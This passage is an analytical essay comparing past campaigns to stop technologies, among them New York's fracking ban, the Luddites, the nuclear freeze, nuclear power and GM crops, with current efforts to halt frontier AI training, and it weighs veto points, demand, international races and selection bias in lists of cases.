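Fracking releases gas or oil by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock. When gas companies began leasing land in New York State in 2008, residents feared for their drinking water and campaigned for a ban. The state held back permits while it studied the risks. Dozens of towns passed their own bans, which the state's highest court upheld in 2014. Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a statewide ban that December, and the legislature made it law in 2020.

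Cheap gas made the decision easier because it had made drilling in New York less profitable by 2014. Companies could also drill the same rock formation in Pennsylvania, which became one of the country's largest gas producers. American gas production nearly doubled between 2008 and 2023.

Voters in Denton, Texas, also banned fracking in their city in November 2014, but six months later the state legislature took away Texas cities' power to impose such bans. The Texas government wanted the gas, whereas New York's towns had the support of the courts and their governor.

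### The Luddites

In 1811 English textile workers began breaking machines at night, in the name of an invented leader called Ned Ludd. Bread was expensive, and many of them objected more to employers using machines to make shoddy goods and cut wages than to the machines themselves. They wanted particular machines gone and their old pay restored.

No official with the power to block the machines sided with the Luddites. Most Luddites could not vote, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the wool trade. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Early in 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The Luddites kept some workshops idle for a while and won a few brief wage increases, but the machines spread.

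Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 had more success, though the courts punished them harshly too. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was so cheap in southern England that many farmers had gained little from the machines.

### The nuclear freeze

The American nuclear freeze campaign, unlike the others, tried to stop a race between two hostile governments. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) describes how the idea spread. The proposal passed that year in three districts of western Massachusetts with 59% of the vote, then in ballots covering about a third of the American electorate. The campaign gained supporters because officials in President Ronald Reagan's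 administration suggested that the country could recover from a nuclear war. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York.

The nuclear freeze campaign won the public argument, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped building weapons. Reagan did soften his language, and Harrison gives the protests some credit for that and a little for the 1987 and 1991 treaties that reduced the two countries' arsenals. Those treaties also required a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted them.

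### What the successful campaigns shared

| Case | Demand | Trigger | Veto point | Length of the stop | Where it went ahead | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | Keep Zwentendorf shut | Plant ready to start | Referendum | Since 1978 | Neighbouring countries | Decisive |
| Nuclear power, United States | No new reactors | Three Mile Island, though orders had already collapsed | Federal licences, courts, states | About 30 years | France, later China | Partial, with demand and cost probably more important |
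| Nuclear power, Germany | Close all reactors | Fukushima, 2011 | Federal government | Since 2023 | France | Large |
| GM crops, EU | Ban them | First imports and mad cow disease, 1996 | National governments, supermarkets | Six years for approvals, and few crops since | North and South America | Large |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Stop riskier experiments | Harvard's planned laboratory, 1976 | City council | Seven months | Other universities | Decisive |
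| Fracking, New York | Ban it | Gas leases from 2008 | Governor, state agency, towns | Since 2008 | Pennsylvania, Texas | Large, helped by cheap gas |
| Luddites | Remove machines, restore pay | Wage cuts and dear bread, 1811 | None | No lasting stop | Across Britain | Failed |
| Nuclear freeze | Both superpowers stop adding weapons | Reagan's arms build-up | Congress, president and Moscow | No stop | Both superpowers | Failed, with some later influence |

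In most of the successful cases, the technology was tied to a specific place, such as a reactor, a field or a drilling site, where opponents could protest and recruit neighbours. They also needed only one body to refuse. Five of the EU's fifteen governments could hold up a crop that the other ten might have accepted, whereas the freeze campaign had to persuade two governments that distrusted each other.

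People could also do without these technologies. Austria could use hydropower instead of nuclear power, and European shoppers could buy maize that wasn't genetically modified. CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, could be replaced too. Harrison notes that the manufacturer DuPont came to support a treaty against them in the 1980s because it expected to profit from the replacements.

Weak commercial demand helped the movements in the United States, where utilities had too many power plants, and in New York, where gas was cheap. Germany is the exception, because its reactors were very profitable. Closing them took decades of campaigning, an anti-nuclear party in government and a nuclear disaster abroad.

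The successful movements had so much in common that we can't tell from eight cases which feature mattered most. Austria, for example, had a visible plant, a binding vote and plenty of hydropower, and the outcome might have changed if any one of these had been missing.

### How AI compares

A data centre is at least as good a target for protesters as a reactor. Fortune reported that more Americans oppose having a data centre nearby than oppose a nuclear plant, and opponents have already blocked or delayed many projects. But an electricity company that loses a reactor loses the power it would have made for that region, whereas an AI company that loses a site in Virginia can train the same model in Texas and still sell it in Virginia. Once the model exists, anyone who has the files can copy them.

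Frontier training also has no obvious regulator that could block it. Every American reactor needs a federal licence, so opponents always knew which agency to challenge. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and thousands of local governments handle approvals for data centres. If Congress required a licence for large training runs, even one that was easy to get, later campaigners could pressure the agency that issued it. Companies that now ask for federal safety rules may regret doing so if the rules include such a licence.

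Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier models that companies could sell. But if training stopped, users could keep their existing models and would find them good enough for much of what they do. They would lose future benefits, such as new medicines, that most of them cannot yet picture. People tend to miss such benefits less than something they already have, so it is easier to persuade voters to support a halt to training than a ban on chatbots.

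The biggest difference between AI and American nuclear power is demand. In 1975 utilities had far more capacity than they needed. Today the main American data-centre markets have almost no spare capacity and Anthropic's sales are growing fast, so opponents of AI are trying to stop buildings that the industry needs. If sales disappointed for several years, companies would start cancelling data centres, and protests that now delay projects by a few months could end them. Historians might then disagree about whether protest or falling demand had stopped AI, as they do about reactors.

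Governments also see AI as a race, which they never did with GM maize. Campaigners have influenced weapons policy. Harrison credits protest with a small part in Sweden's decision to drop its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s and in Kazakhstan's decision to give up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. But Sweden saw little military value in a small arsenal, and neither country was in a race for first place like the one between the United States and China over AI.

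The freeze campaign partly avoided this problem by asking both sides to stop, so supporters did not have to defend disarming alone. An AI treaty would also have to look fair to both sides. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study reviewed in the paper concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see an AI pause the same way if American companies were ahead when it began.

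AI is also past the stage at which technologies are easiest to stop. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to test equipment in Sweden for research into cooling the planet with reflective particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected in an open letter, and the university's advisory committee put the test on hold about a month later. Harrison suspects that universities give in to public pressure more readily than companies do. He thinks universities still led AI research in the 2010s, and that this may have been the best time to protest against AI.

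### Arguing from history

The usual case against the campaigners comes from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in *The Coming Wave*. He argues that general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy as electricity did, cannot be held back for long. Japan's rulers shut out most foreign influence for more than two centuries, but the country eventually had to adopt Western technology.

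Harrison replies that two centuries is a long time, and that even a short pause might be enough to make AI safe. He also thinks electricity is a poor comparison because individual tinkerers developed it, while a handful of companies with billions of dollars build frontier AI. He sees restraining them as more like restraining the chemical or nuclear industry. His first point is stronger than his second. A few large companies are easier to regulate than many tinkerers, but they can also pay for lobbyists and move their work abroad. The first point has a weakness too, because Japan's isolation ended when American warships arrived, and people who worry about a Chinese lead fear something similar.

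Lovely wants AI campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze because its demand was simple and won over people from both parties. According to Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), a group that wants to freeze AI has done so. Rothman, a conservative writer, is scornful, and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Lovely is right that a simple demand can draw enough people to fill Central Park. But the freeze's supporters won ballot after ballot and still could not stop the arms race, which should worry anyone who plans to copy them.

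Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has many ordinary uses, that private companies develop it, and that software is harder to detect than a missile. She answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ, because we can also learn from a policy that worked for missiles but would fail for AI. Old proposals also make ambitious new ones seem less outlandish. These are good reasons to study the cases, but they don't make a halt more likely.

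Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* criticises people who compare AI sceptics to the hand weavers of the early 19th century and call resistance hopeless. The criticism is reasonable, because the failure of one badly placed movement is weak evidence that others will fail.

The successes are a biased sample as well. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that many people thought such technologies inevitable at the time. The research group AI Impacts also looks for restraint deliberately, and its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of the harm it might do to others. These lists show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because nobody has counted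 the attempts. For example, 160 successes would be a success rate of 50% if people had tried to stop 320 technologies, but 1% if they had tried to stop 16,000.

Many of the listed cases may not involve popular pressure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast that treats a deliberate slowdown of AI as possible, mentions home genetic tests, which largely disappeared from the American market between 2013 and 2017 because of a regulator rather than public pressure. Harrison mentions a claim that electric cars lost to petrol ones a century ago partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. He is more careful with the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971 after dozens of groups had lobbied against it. He leaves it out because rising costs and technical problems may have mattered more.

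The bias can also make successes look rarer than they were. A technology that people abandoned early leaves no products or company archives and attracts few historians, so some successful movements are probably missing from the record.

Researchers can avoid both problems by studying every project of a given kind. *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?* (Aldrich and Berndt, 2016) covers more than 200 nuclear projects that American companies announced between 1954 and 1996, barely half of which ever produced power commercially. Because the data include plants that opened as well as those that failed, researchers can test whether protest made failure more likely. A similar study of AI would follow every proposed data centre, with or without protests, and check whether the computers ended up somewhere else.
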